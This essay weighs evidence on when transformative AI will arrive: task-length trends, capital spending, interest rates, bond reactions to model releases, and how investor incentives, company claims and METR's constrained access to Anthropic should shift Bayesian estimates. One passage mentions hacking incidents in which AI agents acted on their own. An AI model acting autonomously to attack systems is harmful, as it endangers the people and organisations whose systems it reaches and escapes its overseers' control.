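If the target is tasks that take a person a working year, the near-term premise requires the length of real tasks AI can complete to keep growing, though it can grow somewhat more slowly than the doubling every seven months that METR found for 2019 to 2025. The premise doesn't depend on the much faster pace of recent years. These dates are for the ability alone, and slow adoption by firms would delay AI's effects on society.

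Naam's figures for June to October are strong evidence against a four-month doubling time on such work, because at that rate the tasks would have doubled in length. They are much weaker evidence against a nine-month doubling time, which would have lengthened the tasks by only about 36%. An increase of that size would be hard to tell from no increase, because the method was revised and the mix of tasks was changing. Another year of figures from OpenAI, collected in the same way, would distinguish a nine-month doubling time from no growth. At a nine-month doubling time, the tasks that AI reliably completes for its researchers should be about 40 minutes long by October 2027.

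## What investment and market prices say about arrival dates

Better measurements of AI's work on real tasks will take another year, so many people look at investment and market prices instead. Investment can change when transformative AI arrives, because it pays for the chips and researchers behind AI progress. Investment and prices may also reflect what informed people expect, but this signal is much harder to interpret.

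### When budgets stop growing

In February 2026, the four largest US technology companies planned about $650 billion in capital spending for the year, according to Liberal.gr's *BofA*, a Greek news report that cites Bloomberg. After their first-quarter results, the planned total rose to about $725 billion, 77% more than they spent in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. Much of this money is for AI data centres and chips.

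Toby Ord argues that progress will slow when spending can no longer grow this fast. In a 2026 discussion of his essays on the Effective Altruism Forum, he expected "appreciable slowing in 2027+". The computing power companies can buy each year has grown partly because chips have gradually improved, but mostly because budgets have increased, and budgets can't keep growing this fast for long. If their spending kept growing 77% a year, the four companies would spend $7.1 trillion in 2030, more than a fifth of current US GDP.

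Davidson assumed that a dollar buys roughly a third more computing power each year. At that rate, yearly purchases of computing power double about every ten months if budgets grow by 77% a year, but every 29 months if budgets stay flat. If the length of the tasks AI can do depends only on computing power, the time it takes to double also triples when budgets stop growing.

AI now reliably does 16-minute tasks for OpenAI's researchers. If that length doubles every nine months, AI will reliably do tasks that take a working year by 2036. If budgets stop growing at the end of 2029 and the doubling time rises to 27 months, AI will reach that point in about 2049. Transformative AI could then be decades away because money ran short, even if it was no harder to build than people had assumed. A great deal depends on how far AI gets while budgets are still growing. With a doubling time of four months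 before the slowdown and twelve months after it, AI would reach working-year tasks in 2033.

This calculation leaves out better algorithms, which also let AI do longer tasks. METR found that faster growth in training compute did not explain the recent speed-up at Anthropic. AI that does research could partly make up for a flat budget, but researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so a shortage would slow algorithmic progress too.

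Revenue could also postpone the limit. Anthropic took in about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 47% more than in the second, and spent about $5 billion of it on infrastructure and computing power, according to Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* (2026). OpenAI told investors in October that its revenue had reached a yearly rate of $50 billion, according to a source cited in The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). At these rates, the two companies together take in about $118 billion a year. That is still small beside the four big spenders' $725 billion, although those four also sell AI services of their own.

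Heavy spending therefore raises the probability that transformative AI will arrive in the next few years. If it doesn't arrive by then and budgets level off, the chance in each later year will be lower, and the wait could be long.

### What a bet reveals about the person who makes it

Spending $725 billion can make sense for investors even if they think AGI is unlikely. If AGI would return thirty times the investment, a 10% chance of it gives an expected return of three times the investment (0.1 × 30 = 3), even if investors lose everything otherwise. They would break even on average if the chance of AGI were 3.3% (1 ÷ 30). If they would get back 80% of their money without AGI, because ordinary AI products also make money, the break-even chance falls to 0.7%.

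Returns that large are available mainly to early investors. Anthropic was worth around $20 billion as recently as 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype*, and about $1.5 trillion when it sold shares to the public in November 2026. A thirtyfold rise from there would make it worth $45 trillion. Someone who buys now hoping to triple their money needs a one-in-three chance of success, which takes much more confidence than early investors needed. But selling programming tools might be enough to triple the company's value, so a buyer can be that confident without expecting AGI. Loans are even weaker evidence about AGI, because lenders get only their money back with interest, however well AI does, and so need borrowers who will probably be able to pay.

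David Cahn, a partner at the investment firm Sequoia Capital, argues instead that only AGI would justify the spending now planned. If he is right, companies can't be counting on ordinary AI products to pay for their data centres.

Anthropic has nearly $900 billion in computing commitments, according to *Anthropic's blockbuster debut tests Wall Street's faith in AI boom* (2026). At the third-quarter rate, its entire revenue would take roughly 13 years to cover them. If the commitments run for ten years, they cost about $90 billion a year, more than four times what Anthropic now spends on infrastructure and computing. However, four more quarters of 47% growth would multiply its revenue by 4.7, which would be enough to cover that annual cost without AGI. That growth may not last, since Anthropic's figures imply that it had already slowed from about 143% in the second quarter to 47% in the third.

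Cahn's claim is therefore plausible for the largest plans but unproven. Even if true, it shows only what would have to happen for the spending to pay off, not how likely that is. Companies may have made a reasonable bet on a 10% chance, or simply a bad bet.

### What interest rates should do

Bond prices reflect expectations about the whole economy, so they might show whether investors expect AI to transform it. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that anyone who expects it soon has less reason to save. If AI is about to make people far richer, they will need their savings less. If it is about to kill everyone, nobody will be left to spend them. Either way, people save less, and borrowers have to offer higher real interest rates, which are rates after subtracting inflation. The simplest version of the argument is the Ramsey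 rule:

r = ρ + γg

Here r is the real interest rate, and ρ is the rate at which people discount the future, including for the chance that they will not live to see it. The growth rate of consumption is g, and γ measures how strongly people prefer steady consumption to having little now and much more later. With ρ at 1% and γ at 1, growth of 2% gives a real rate of 3%. If everyone knew that AI would raise growth to 30%, the rate would be 31%. An expected catastrophe also raises the rate, because it increases ρ.

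Actual rates were much lower. In an earlier online version of the argument, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish noted that the US 30-year real rate ended 2022 at 1.6%, and that Britain had sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a yield of −2.4% in 2021. They concluded that investors were decisively rejecting timelines of ten years or less. Either investors were right, or they were badly wrong and anyone who recognized the mistake could profit by betting that rates would rise.

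The 31% example makes the signal look stronger than it is, because it assumes that everybody knows what will happen. Suppose instead that ten years from now AI will either raise growth to 30% or leave it at 2%. A bond that pays $1 after 30 years is worth 41 cents today if growth stays at 2%, and less than a fifth of a cent if growth rises to 30%. With an even chance of each, the bond is worth about 20 cents, which implies an interest rate of only 5.3%. The table gives the rate for other probabilities, with ρ and γ as before.

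| Chance that growth jumps to 30% in ten years | 30-year real interest rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.3% |
| 25% | 4.0% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 75% | 7.6% |

The results are almost the same for a catastrophe in ten years, because savers who die get nothing from their bonds. A 10% chance adds about a third of a percentage point to the 30-year real rate, which is too little to distinguish from normal fluctuations. In 2022 alone, the US 30-year real rate rose from below zero to 1.6%. A 50% chance adds 2.3 points, which should be visible. Low rates are therefore some evidence that investors reject the near-term premise, but they are too imprecise to distinguish a 2% chance from a 15% one.

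### What the simple rule leaves out

The Ramsey rule also leaves out precautionary saving. When consumption growth is uncertain, people save more in case things go badly, which lowers interest rates. A fuller version of the rule accounts for this by subtracting half of γ² times the variance of growth. News about AI could therefore raise expected growth and still lower interest rates, if it also made growth uncertain enough.

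Chow and his co-authors also discuss two cases in which growth would not reduce the desire to save. People might care only about how their consumption compares with other people's, so everyone getting richer at once would change nothing. Or AI might create new goods so attractive that even very rich people still badly want more money. In both cases, expecting extinction would still raise interest rates. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) makes a similar objection, that economic growth is not really one thing.

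If the gains from AI are unequal, expecting it could raise interest rates or even lower them. In Maresca's *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), richer households will control more of the automated labour once AI arrives, so everyone competes to build up wealth beforehand. This raises one-year interest rates to between 10% and 16%. In a later model by Maresca, rates fall to near zero while growth rises from 2% to 11%, according to the abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). The gains in that model go mainly to people who own risky assets. People who hold safe bonds may expect AI to reduce their wages, so they want to save more.

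Chow and his co-authors found that higher real rates on inflation-linked bonds in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada tended to precede faster growth over the next ten years. But none of those countries grew at anything close to 30% a year or automated most of its labour. This evidence supports the rule that higher growth goes with higher rates for ordinary changes in growth, but Maresca's later model is a reason to doubt that the rule applies to AI.

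### How bonds reacted to new models

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) studied US government bond yields, the interest rates that the bonds' prices imply, around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. If new models raise hopes of growth, the Ramsey rule predicts that yields should rise instead.

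They checked whether chance could explain the fall by measuring how yields moved around 5,000 sets of random trading days from the same years. The fall in the three weeks either side of a release was larger than chance would usually produce, even after a correction for testing many bonds, but the fall over six weeks either side was not. They also split the releases by whether forecasters on Metaculus had moved their date for general AI earlier or later, and found a clear fall only around the 17 releases where the date had moved earlier.

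Taken literally, Andrews and Farboodi's simplest model implies that each release cut expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or cut the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 points. Over 30 releases, expected growth would have fallen by about 1.5 points, which is hard to believe of investors who were watching AI improve. Andrews and Farboodi call the model's assumptions implausible and discuss other explanations. For example, AI might enrich people who save a lot, and their extra savings would lower rates. Kung, Lustig and Paron suggest in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that faster growth would improve the government's finances and make its debt safer. But the price of insurance against a US default moved little around the releases, which counts against this explanation.

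*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) makes the result even harder to interpret. Björkegren added open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, for a total of 47 models. Yields fell by about 0.1 points around closed releases, rose by about as much around open ones, and hardly moved when he pooled the two. Unlike Andrews and Farboodi, he found no meaningful difference between releases that moved the Metaculus date earlier and those that moved it later. If bonds were reacting to the approach of AGI, the direction in which the date moved should have mattered more than a model's licence. Investors may care more about who will profit from AI than about when AGI will arrive, or the release dates may have coincided with other news.

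Investment data give a more optimistic picture than bond yields. Wachter and Wachter's *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (2026), as summarized by Andrews and Farboodi, uses technology companies' capital spending and industry forecasts to infer that expected growth is high, though with large uncertainty. But this result is based on the plans of companies building AI, while bond yields reflect the decisions of everyone who saves.

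Interest rates have still not risen as the original argument would require. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), recorded on 31 March, Halperin discussed why Silicon Valley's growth expectations were not yet showing up in rates. Even a large rise now would not clearly show that investors expect transformative AI, because heavy government borrowing or fear of inflation could also cause one. In September and October, fund managers named a disorderly rise in bond yields as the biggest risk to the world economy, according to Kommersant's *Bank of America*.

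The weight to give the low rates depends on whether investors would know if transformative AI were near. Forecasters with good records have badly underestimated AI, so investors may be doing the same. Suppose there is a 40% chance that investors would have noticed and pushed rates up if transformative AI were near, and a 5% chance that rates would be high anyway if it were far off. Low rates are then about 1.6 times as likely if it is far off as if it is near (0.95/0.6). This is modest evidence for a late date, and Maresca's later model would weaken it further.

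### November 2026

Bank of America surveyed fund managers between 6 and 12 November 2026. A record net 38% said companies were overinvesting, and 52% expected at least one of the largest AI infrastructure companies to announce a spending cut within six months, according to Mint's *AI boom euphoria fades*. Only 30% had expected such a cut a month earlier. Globes' *לראשונה זה 20 שנה*, an Israeli report on the same survey, makes clear that the 38% referred to capital spending in general, although many other reports described it as a judgement on AI. Shares in chip companies had fallen 27% since early October.

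Fund managers had made the same complaint a year before. In November 2025, 45% of them named an AI bubble as the biggest risk, according to Asianet Newsable's *BofA Survey Finds Most Fund Managers Now Worried About Overinvestment*, compared with 34% in November 2026. Between the two surveys, the big technology companies increased their spending plans enormously, and AI proved theorems that researchers had expected to take decades. The earlier warning may still prove right about profits, but it didn't help predict what AI could do a year later.

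If the 52% of fund managers who expect a spending cut are right, the slowdown Ord expects could begin well before budgets reach any economic limit. The survey is therefore better evidence of how much money AI will get than of whether AGI is near.

Anthropic priced its shares at $83, above its planned range of $70 to $78. On 19 November, their first day of trading, they opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). The share offering was the largest in history, but the Nasdaq fell 2.3% the same day. One investment manager told the Wall Street Journal, in a report carried by the Hindustan Times, that "the jury is still out" on the offering as a barometer for AI shares.

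Some of this demand came from buyers without a view about AI. Index funds have to buy whatever enters their index, and one research firm estimated that they would take up to 30% of the offered shares by the end of the year. An analyst quoted in the same report thought some buyers simply did not want to miss out.

Anthropic could be worth this price without AGI. At the close, it was worth about $1.8 trillion, counting shares it has promised to employees. If investors pay 25 times yearly profit for a successful company, this corresponds to an eventual profit of $72 billion a year. That would be a great success, but the largest technology companies already earn this much or more without having transformed the economy. The price also cannot measure how much investors fear a catastrophe because, as The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026) points out,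 nothing they own will matter if the worst warnings come true.

Estimates of Anthropic's value also fell as its reported AI progress sped up. According to The Paypers, prospective buyers valued the company at up to $2 trillion in early October and between $1.2 and $1.3 trillion a month later. The second estimate followed a 6.4% fall in the Nasdaq 100 on 5 November, the day METR reported that Anthropic's progress had sped up.

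### Crashes and booms

AI shares could crash for reasons unrelated to how hard AI is to build. Companies may have borrowed too much, or voters may turn against data centres. Shares could even fall because capable AI is getting easier to make. The Hindustan Times reports that some investors worry about rivals that offer cheaper, open-source tools. A price war between companies selling capable systems would hurt profits while helping the technology spread.

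Large falls are also common after big share offerings. In a study of 32 of the largest, more than half of the companies lost at least 50% of their value at some point in their first year, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (2026). If Anthropic's shares halve by November 2027, that would therefore be typical, and only weak evidence that transformative AI is far off. For someone who thinks such a fall is 50% likely if transformative AI is near and 60% likely if it is decades away, it would multiply the odds of a late date by only 1.2.

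A boom is equally poor evidence that AGI is near. Stringham (2026), in *Investor skepticism won't end the AI era. It will fix it*, compares asking whether AI is overvalued today with asking the same about the internet in 1996. Internet shares soared until March 2000 and then collapsed, but the internet changed the economy over the next two decades. Neither the peak nor the crash was a good guide to when that change would come. Investors in a boom may be paying for profits from existing products, for a small chance of an enormous payoff, or for shares they expect to resell at a higher price.

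A crash could still delay transformative AI by cutting off its funding. If the four big companies cut their spending in 2027 to its 2025 level, and then increased it by 77% a year as before, they would return to the 2026 level in 2028, two years behind. That delay would make the near-term premise false for someone who expected transformative AI in 2035. Pushing the date past 2046 would take a much longer collapse in funding.

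## Why investor incentives and surprising gains point in opposite directions

The money behind AI also affects what people say about it. Each of Anthropic's seven founders planned to sell about $250 million of shares when the company went public in November 2026, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. They have made non-binding pledges to eventually give away 80% of their shares, but they still gain when investors believe AI will soon be far more powerful. Many sceptics think this is a good reason not to believe the founders.

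Suspicion about investor incentives reduces the weight of what companies say about AI, while the surprising results of the past two years raise the probability that transformative AI is near. Both considerations matter, though by very different amounts. In public debate, one side tends to cite the incentives and the other the results, as if only one could matter.

### The incentive argument

The argument runs as follows:

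1. People who say that AI is near gain if others believe them.
2. They would say so whether or not it was true.
3. A statement that people would make either way is weak evidence.
4. Their saying that AI is near is therefore weak evidence that it is.

The first premise is plainly true of company leaders. The second is harder to establish, since nobody can observe what these people would say if the facts were different. The third follows from Bayes' rule, because a statement that people would make whether or not it was true has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

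Loose definitions make the second premise more plausible. In 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he was "70 to 80% there" on AGI and expected it within a couple of years, according to R&D World. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, said AGI had already arrived. His standard was an AI agent that creates a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars, and he said 100,000 such agents would have no chance of building Nvidia. By that standard, someone can truthfully announce AGI even if transformative AI is still decades away.

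Marcus makes a broad version of this argument. In a lecture at the Royal Society in October 2025, he said that society was making "literally a trillion dollar bet" on AGI being close. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, he writes that hype has made AI companies tremendously wealthy on a promise they have not yet kept. He also blames people who warn of an imminent catastrophe, whom he calls "nominally independent" of the companies. He argues that by announcing that language models would soon change the world, they gave the companies free publicity and encouraged the White House to see the technology as critical to the nation's survival. He worries that people will ignore the warnings when AGI does arrive, as in the story of the boy who cried wolf.

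People who take near-term AGI seriously use a narrower version of this argument. Anthropic had appeared to claim that its Mythos model made staff four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* interpreted this as meaning that AI helped as much as if every technical employee did four hours of work in each hour, and called that very unlikely. The post's rough guess was 1.55 times. One commenter accepted that language models had improved enormously but distrusted the higher figure because of the "long, long, long history of very smart AI company employees" who felt that their next model was a sea change.

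This narrower version doesn't imply that anyone is lying. It also leaves the underlying question open, because the Redwood post's author would have radically shortened his timelines if he had come to believe the figure of four.

### Discounting a claim leads back to the prior

If executives are equally likely to say that transformative AI is near whether or not it is, their saying so should not make a listener think it more or less likely.

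Executives' optimism counts against near-term AI only if they are more likely to express it when AI is far off than when it is near. This could happen, since a company with weak products and large bills might talk about the future to keep raising money, while a company close to success might keep quiet to avoid attention from regulators. If executives call AI near with a probability of 0.7 when it is near and 0.9 when it isn't, their claims lower a 20% estimate that AI is near to 16%. But anyone making this argument has to show that companies behave this way, not just that executives profit from hype.

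Marcus has other reasons for expecting AGI to take longer. His essay lists technical failings from 2025, such as language models' lack of stable models of the world and their poor estimates of how likely their own beliefs are to be true. These failings are evidence about AI regardless of how much anyone has invested, so his case for a late date depends on them far more than on the argument about money.

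Executives' incentives also make their statements more informative when they say AI is far off. Suppose they call AI near 90% of the time when it is and 80% of the time when it isn't, and otherwise say it is far off. They would then say it is far off 10% of the time when it is near and 20% of the time when it isn't. Hearing an executive say so would halve the odds that AI is near, which lowers a 20% estimate to 11%.

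### A worked example

Suppose a listener starts out thinking there is a 20% chance (odds of 1 to 4) that transformative AI will arrive within ten years. The numbers in this example are illustrative, and 20% is well above the priors that Davidson's method gives.

Executives say that AI is near, which they do with a probability of 0.9 if it is and 0.8 if it isn't. The ratio is 1.125, so the odds become 1.125 to 4, or 22%. Then a new model does much better than forecasters expected. The listener thinks a gain like this has a probability of 0.6 if transformative AI is near and 0.2 if it isn't, which gives a ratio of 3. That evidence alone would raise the estimate to 43%. With the executives' claims as well, the calculation is:

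1/4 × 1.125 × 3 = 3.375/4, or about 46%

Most of the increase comes from the surprising gain. Someone who rejects the executives' claims completely should still be at 43%, so in this example, doubts about their incentives change the estimate by only three percentage points. Those doubts matter much more to someone who had trusted the executives, because a listener who gave their claims a likelihood ratio of 4 would have gone from 20% to 50% before seeing any results.

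Incentives might affect the result too. Suppose there is some chance, c, that the company would have produced a surprising score whatever the state of AI, for instance by training on very similar tasks or by publishing only its best results. The ratio is then:

(c + (1 − c) × 0.6) / (c + (1 − c) × 0.2)

If c is 3/8, the two probabilities become 0.75 and 0.5, and the ratio falls from 3 to 1.5.

| Evidence the listener counts | Likelihood ratio | Chance that transformative AI is near |
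|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 20% |
| Executives' claims | 1.125 | 22% |
| Surprising gain | 3 | 43% |
| Both | 3.375 | 46% |
| Both, if incentives also inflate the gain | 1.69 | 30% |

If the listener distrusts the source completely, c is 1, the gain has a ratio of 1, and the estimate returns to 22%. Distrust based on incentives can therefore cancel the increase from a surprising gain, but it can't push the estimate below that starting point.

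People who accept this arithmetic can still disagree about how much companies' interests affect their results, and about whether testimony still matters once the results are public.

### How far incentives affect the results

Companies have the least influence over results that anyone can check. Anthropic's mathematician released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis the day after the company's shares started trading. Commercial interests may have influenced the date but could not make an invalid proof pass the independent checkers. Companies have more influence over how benchmark results are reported. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on its own games, but a company that wants publicity can advertise the 99.9% score and leave out the 62.7% from the other set-up.

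Reports from a company's own staff leave the most room for bias. Anthropic's staff reported a 12-fold productivity gain in informal polls, double what they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express. METR objected that a gain for each employee is not the same as an equal gain for the company, Infobae notes. In METR's own survey, 349 technical workers estimated that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, and METR gave reasons to doubt even that. The two figures measure different things, and Anthropic's staff had better models, but a gap this wide is a good reason not to take either at face value.

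Customers have an incentive to find out whether a product works, because they pay for it. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. These customers also look for cheaper options. At Vercel, a platform that sends developers' requests to different AI models, open models handled 13% of the text in April and more than half in August, but Anthropic still received nearly two thirds of the spending. Hype alone doesn't easily explain this pattern, since the same buyers chose cheap models for much of their work and paid more for Claude for the rest. Their purchases show that newer models are useful, though a useful programming tool can be decades away from transforming society.

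Secrecy can also make public results understate progress. Anthropic's unreleased models, for example, showed faster progress than its public ones. A listener who corrects only for exaggeration would miss this.

A ratio near the original is reasonable for mathematics, because outsiders have checked so much of it. A ratio closer to the reduced one is safer for a company's own benchmark scores, and the ratio for staff polls should be very close to 1.

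### Whether results make testimony redundant

Multiplying 1.125 by 3 assumes that the executives' claims add evidence beyond the gain itself, which they may not. If an executive says that AI is near because she has just seen the new model's scores, a listener who has seen the same scores learns nothing more from her claim. Her claim should then have a ratio of 1, which makes the combined estimate 43% instead of 46%.

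But executives also see things that the public can't. Mowshowitz was surprised that METR's finding about the pace of Anthropic's progress surprised so many people, because those with inside information had long said that this information pointed to short timelines. The finding surprised METR's own team too. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher now at METR, had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. These careful outsiders had apparently discounted the insiders' testimony too much.

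That is a good reason to listen to insiders about what is happening in their companies now, but a much weaker reason to trust their predictions about the 2030s, because nobody has private data about those years. Todd scored company leaders' forecasts for the past 18 months as only slightly too optimistic, but most of those forecasts were short-term, and executives could draw on work already under way.

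Insiders can also be sincere and wrong. The programmers in METR's 2025 trial believed that AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. According to the abstract reprinted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, they had expected AI to cut completion time by 24%, while economists had predicted 39% and machine-learning experts 38%. The economists had no obvious stake in the tools, yet their forecast was further from the truth than the programmers'. The AI models in that trial are now old, but the trial shows that having no financial stake does not make an opinion accurate.

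### What companies tell different audiences

Companies gain by telling investors that transformative AI is near, but they may lose by saying so to regulators or in reports on their own safety rules. The second premise of the incentive argument, that companies always gain by saying it, may therefore be false.

For example, Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI had not yet doubled its pace, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). A doubling would have required stricter safeguards under the company's own policy, so Anthropic had a reason to keep the figure low. It may have reported its honest view of an uncertain measurement, but METR's later criticism implies that the figure was too low rather than inflated by hype.

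Anthropic's prospectus, the document a company must publish before selling shares, is also more restrained than many of its leaders' speeches. Mint reports that Anthropic cites an estimate by the research firm IDC that AI will have a cumulative economic impact of $22.5 trillion through 2031, but calls it probably too low. Spread over six years, $22.5 trillion is $3.75 trillion a year, or about 3% of last year's world output. Even twice that would fall far short of an industrial revolution by 2031. Investors can sue over false statements in a prospectus, so Anthropic had a reason to cite a cautious figure even if it privately expected much more.

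In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Anthropic considerably played down the danger of AI in its prospectus. The prospectus lists 88 risks over 93 pages, but he found it mentions the risk to human survival only briefly and treats most problems with controlling AI as ordinary engineering problems. The long list of risks is weak evidence of what Anthropic's leaders expect, because companies disclose anything that might go wrong to protect themselves from lawsuits.

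Anyone making the incentive argument therefore needs to say which audience a claim is meant for. A forecast that attracts investors deserves less weight, and so does a reassuring statement to a regulator.

### Warnings from people outside the companies

Many people who own no shares in an AI company also say that AI is near. The first premise does not apply to them, at least for money from AI sales.

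Marcus objects that these people amplify the companies' claims. If he is right, a listener who treats their warnings as separate evidence is counting the same executive's claim or surprising score twice. An outsider's warning adds the most evidence when the outsider has learned something new, as METR did at Anthropic.

Outsiders have different stakes. People who warn of disaster get attention and donations, and those who changed careers because of AI would find it painful to learn that the danger was remote. But Marcus's account suggests that many of the campaigners are sincere. He says that they wanted to slow AI down but that their warnings sped it up. If he is right about that effect, the hype is also a small reason to expect AI earlier, because it brought money and government interest to the companies building it.

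### Company leaders who ask for a slowdown

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei urged AI companies to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). People usually trust a statement more when it goes against the speaker's interest, and a company that sells AI seems to have a lot to lose from slower progress.

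Anthropic does tell investors in the prospectus that its safety measures could put it behind less cautious competitors. It also warns that its public positions on safety and regulation could lead to "political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", as quoted in Goel's *Inside Anthropic's mega $64 billion IPO*.

However, a company loses much less by slowing down with its rivals than by slowing down alone. Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the whole industry does. In his reading, recursive self-improvement is also the core of the business plan, and Anthropic claims that it will lose to its rivals without it. A joint slowdown would let the leading companies keep their positions while spending less on the race.

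The reactions to Amodei's call fit this commercial explanation. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported it, and warning that their products are dangerously powerful also advertises that power. Huang, whose company sells them chips, and President Trump disagreed with the call. But the reactions would have been much the same if the people who build AI were genuinely afraid, so they do little to show which explanation is right.

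Amodei was also responding to a series of hacking incidents in which AI agents had acted on their own. Those incidents would be a good reason to slow down even if transformative AI were twenty years away. If a call for a slowdown like his is one and a half times as likely when transformative AI is near as when it is not, it would raise a 20% estimate that transformative AI is near to 27%. His call is better evidence than an optimistic forecast, but much weaker than it would be if Anthropic had nothing to gain from a joint slowdown.

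### How independent METR can be

METR's assessment of Anthropic deserves more weight than Anthropic's own claims only if METR could have reached a different conclusion. METR takes no funding from AI companies and can't accept donations from employees of the leading ones. Foundations and individual donors pay for most of its work. But the companies give it "significant free tokens", meaning free use of their models.

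METR needs the companies mainly for access. Of the 22 risk assessments it had listed by September 2026, it labeled 19 as partnerships with the developer. The other three, done without company involvement, covered DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models that anyone can download. An American company that stopped cooperating could therefore prevent most of METR's work on its unreleased models. METR also had a possible future role at stake, since Amodei's September essay, published a month into METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic, named it as a suitable outside evaluator to place inside AI companies.

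Anthropic also had a lot of control over what METR could publish. Mowshowitz explains that their agreement let the company redact anything. METR could only disclose what access it had, that Anthropic had made redactions, and whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence. Its findings do depend on that evidence. METR called its flow of information "relatively narrow". The two Anthropic researchers it worked with most closely collected data, analysed it and commented on the work. Anthropic refused a small number of METR's requests for data.

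METR's access has improved greatly since its first work with these companies. *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, a post from that period, explains that its tests of GPT-4 and Claude were not audits, because confidentiality agreements covered everything and METR had no right to tell outsiders what it found. By 2025 it could publish an evaluation of GPT-5, and Sato, a METR staff member, said the redactions did not affect its conclusions or tone. By November 2026 METR had seen far more, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers have to take more on trust.

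The report came out on 5 November, 12 days before Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a late version of the filing for its share sale. The timing is suspicious only if Anthropic knew which result it wanted. Evidence that AI was speeding up its research supported the business plan it was selling to investors. The same evidence also strengthened the case for regulation and suggested that Anthropic had reached the point at which its own policy requires stricter safeguards. Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and would help other companies go faster. Both reasons are believable, but they don't help a reader check the result.

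METR has shown that it will contradict Anthropic, and it still had access later in the year after criticizing the February risk report. But in May and again in November, METR complained that Anthropic had taken the acceleration of research too lightly. This is good evidence that METR is independent of Anthropic, but weaker evidence that its judgments are independent of its own mission to warn the world about advanced AI. In the six months to August, METR raised about $71 million in commitments, partly to track recursive self-improvement. Donors might give less for this work if METR kept finding that little was happening.

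METR's less exciting results are a better test of that second kind of independence. It published the trial in which AI slowed programmers down, as well as evidence that code passing automatic tests usually failed human review. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR also disclosed disagreement within its own team in the Anthropic report. An organisation that only wanted to alarm people would have little reason to publish any of this.

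Even a small doubt about the process makes the report much weaker evidence. Suppose that METR, with full freedom, would report a doubling with probability 0.8 if research had really sped up that much and 0.2 if it hadn't. The report would then be four times as likely if the speedup were real. If there is a one-in-four chance that narrow access or other pressures would have produced the same conclusion either way, the probabilities become 0.85 and 0.4, and the ratio falls to about 2.1. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress could subpoena Anthropic and read the full report, a remedy that doesn't depend on anyone's goodwill.

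### Sceptics have stakes too

Sceptics usually have much less money at stake than the founders of Anthropic. Marcus sold the AI company he built to Uber, so he no longer gains or loses with it, but his reputation is still at stake. He has argued since 1998 that neural networks struggle outside the situations they have been trained on, and he told the Royal Society that a 2022 paper against scaling had got him "excommunicated" from the field. If large language models led directly to AGI, he would have been publicly wrong for decades, and the rival approach he recommends, which combines several kinds of AI, would look less necessary.

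The size of a person's stake matters less than whether they would say something different if the facts were different. Suppose a committed sceptic has a 90% chance of saying AI is far off if it is, and an 80% chance of saying so if it isn't. His statement lowers a listener's estimate that transformative AI is near from 20% to about 18%. Combined with the executives' claims, it leaves the estimate at exactly 20%.

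A change of mind deserves more weight than another statement from someone who has always held the same view. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, wrote the best-known essay in favour of relying on computing power instead of human ingenuity. By October 2025 he had publicly turned against language models as the way forward and praised Marcus for having said so first. He gained little by revising a view that had made him famous. METR's report of an acceleration that its team had not expected deserves similar weight. Neither settles when transformative AI will arrive, and Sutton's change of mind came before the mathematical results of 2026.

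As with companies, a sceptic's specific claims matter more than his interests. Marcus predicted that GPT-5 would disappoint, and many users were unhappy with it. But he wrote in 2025 that he saw no sign of AI outcompeting human scientists and technologists except at menial work such as completing lines of code. That claim now looks wrong, since AI has proved theorems that mathematicians could not. His complaint about reliability has held up much better. He has also written that "even if we have 10-20 years", society should work much harder on AI safety. Counted from 2026, that means 2036 to 2046, the period between the near-term premise and the difficulty premise, so his remark gives little support to a firm belief in either.

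### Who becomes a forecaster

Forecasters can be biased as a group even if each is honest and has nothing to gain. People who expect transformative AI soon have a strong reason to forecast it, while people who think it is decades away usually work on something else.

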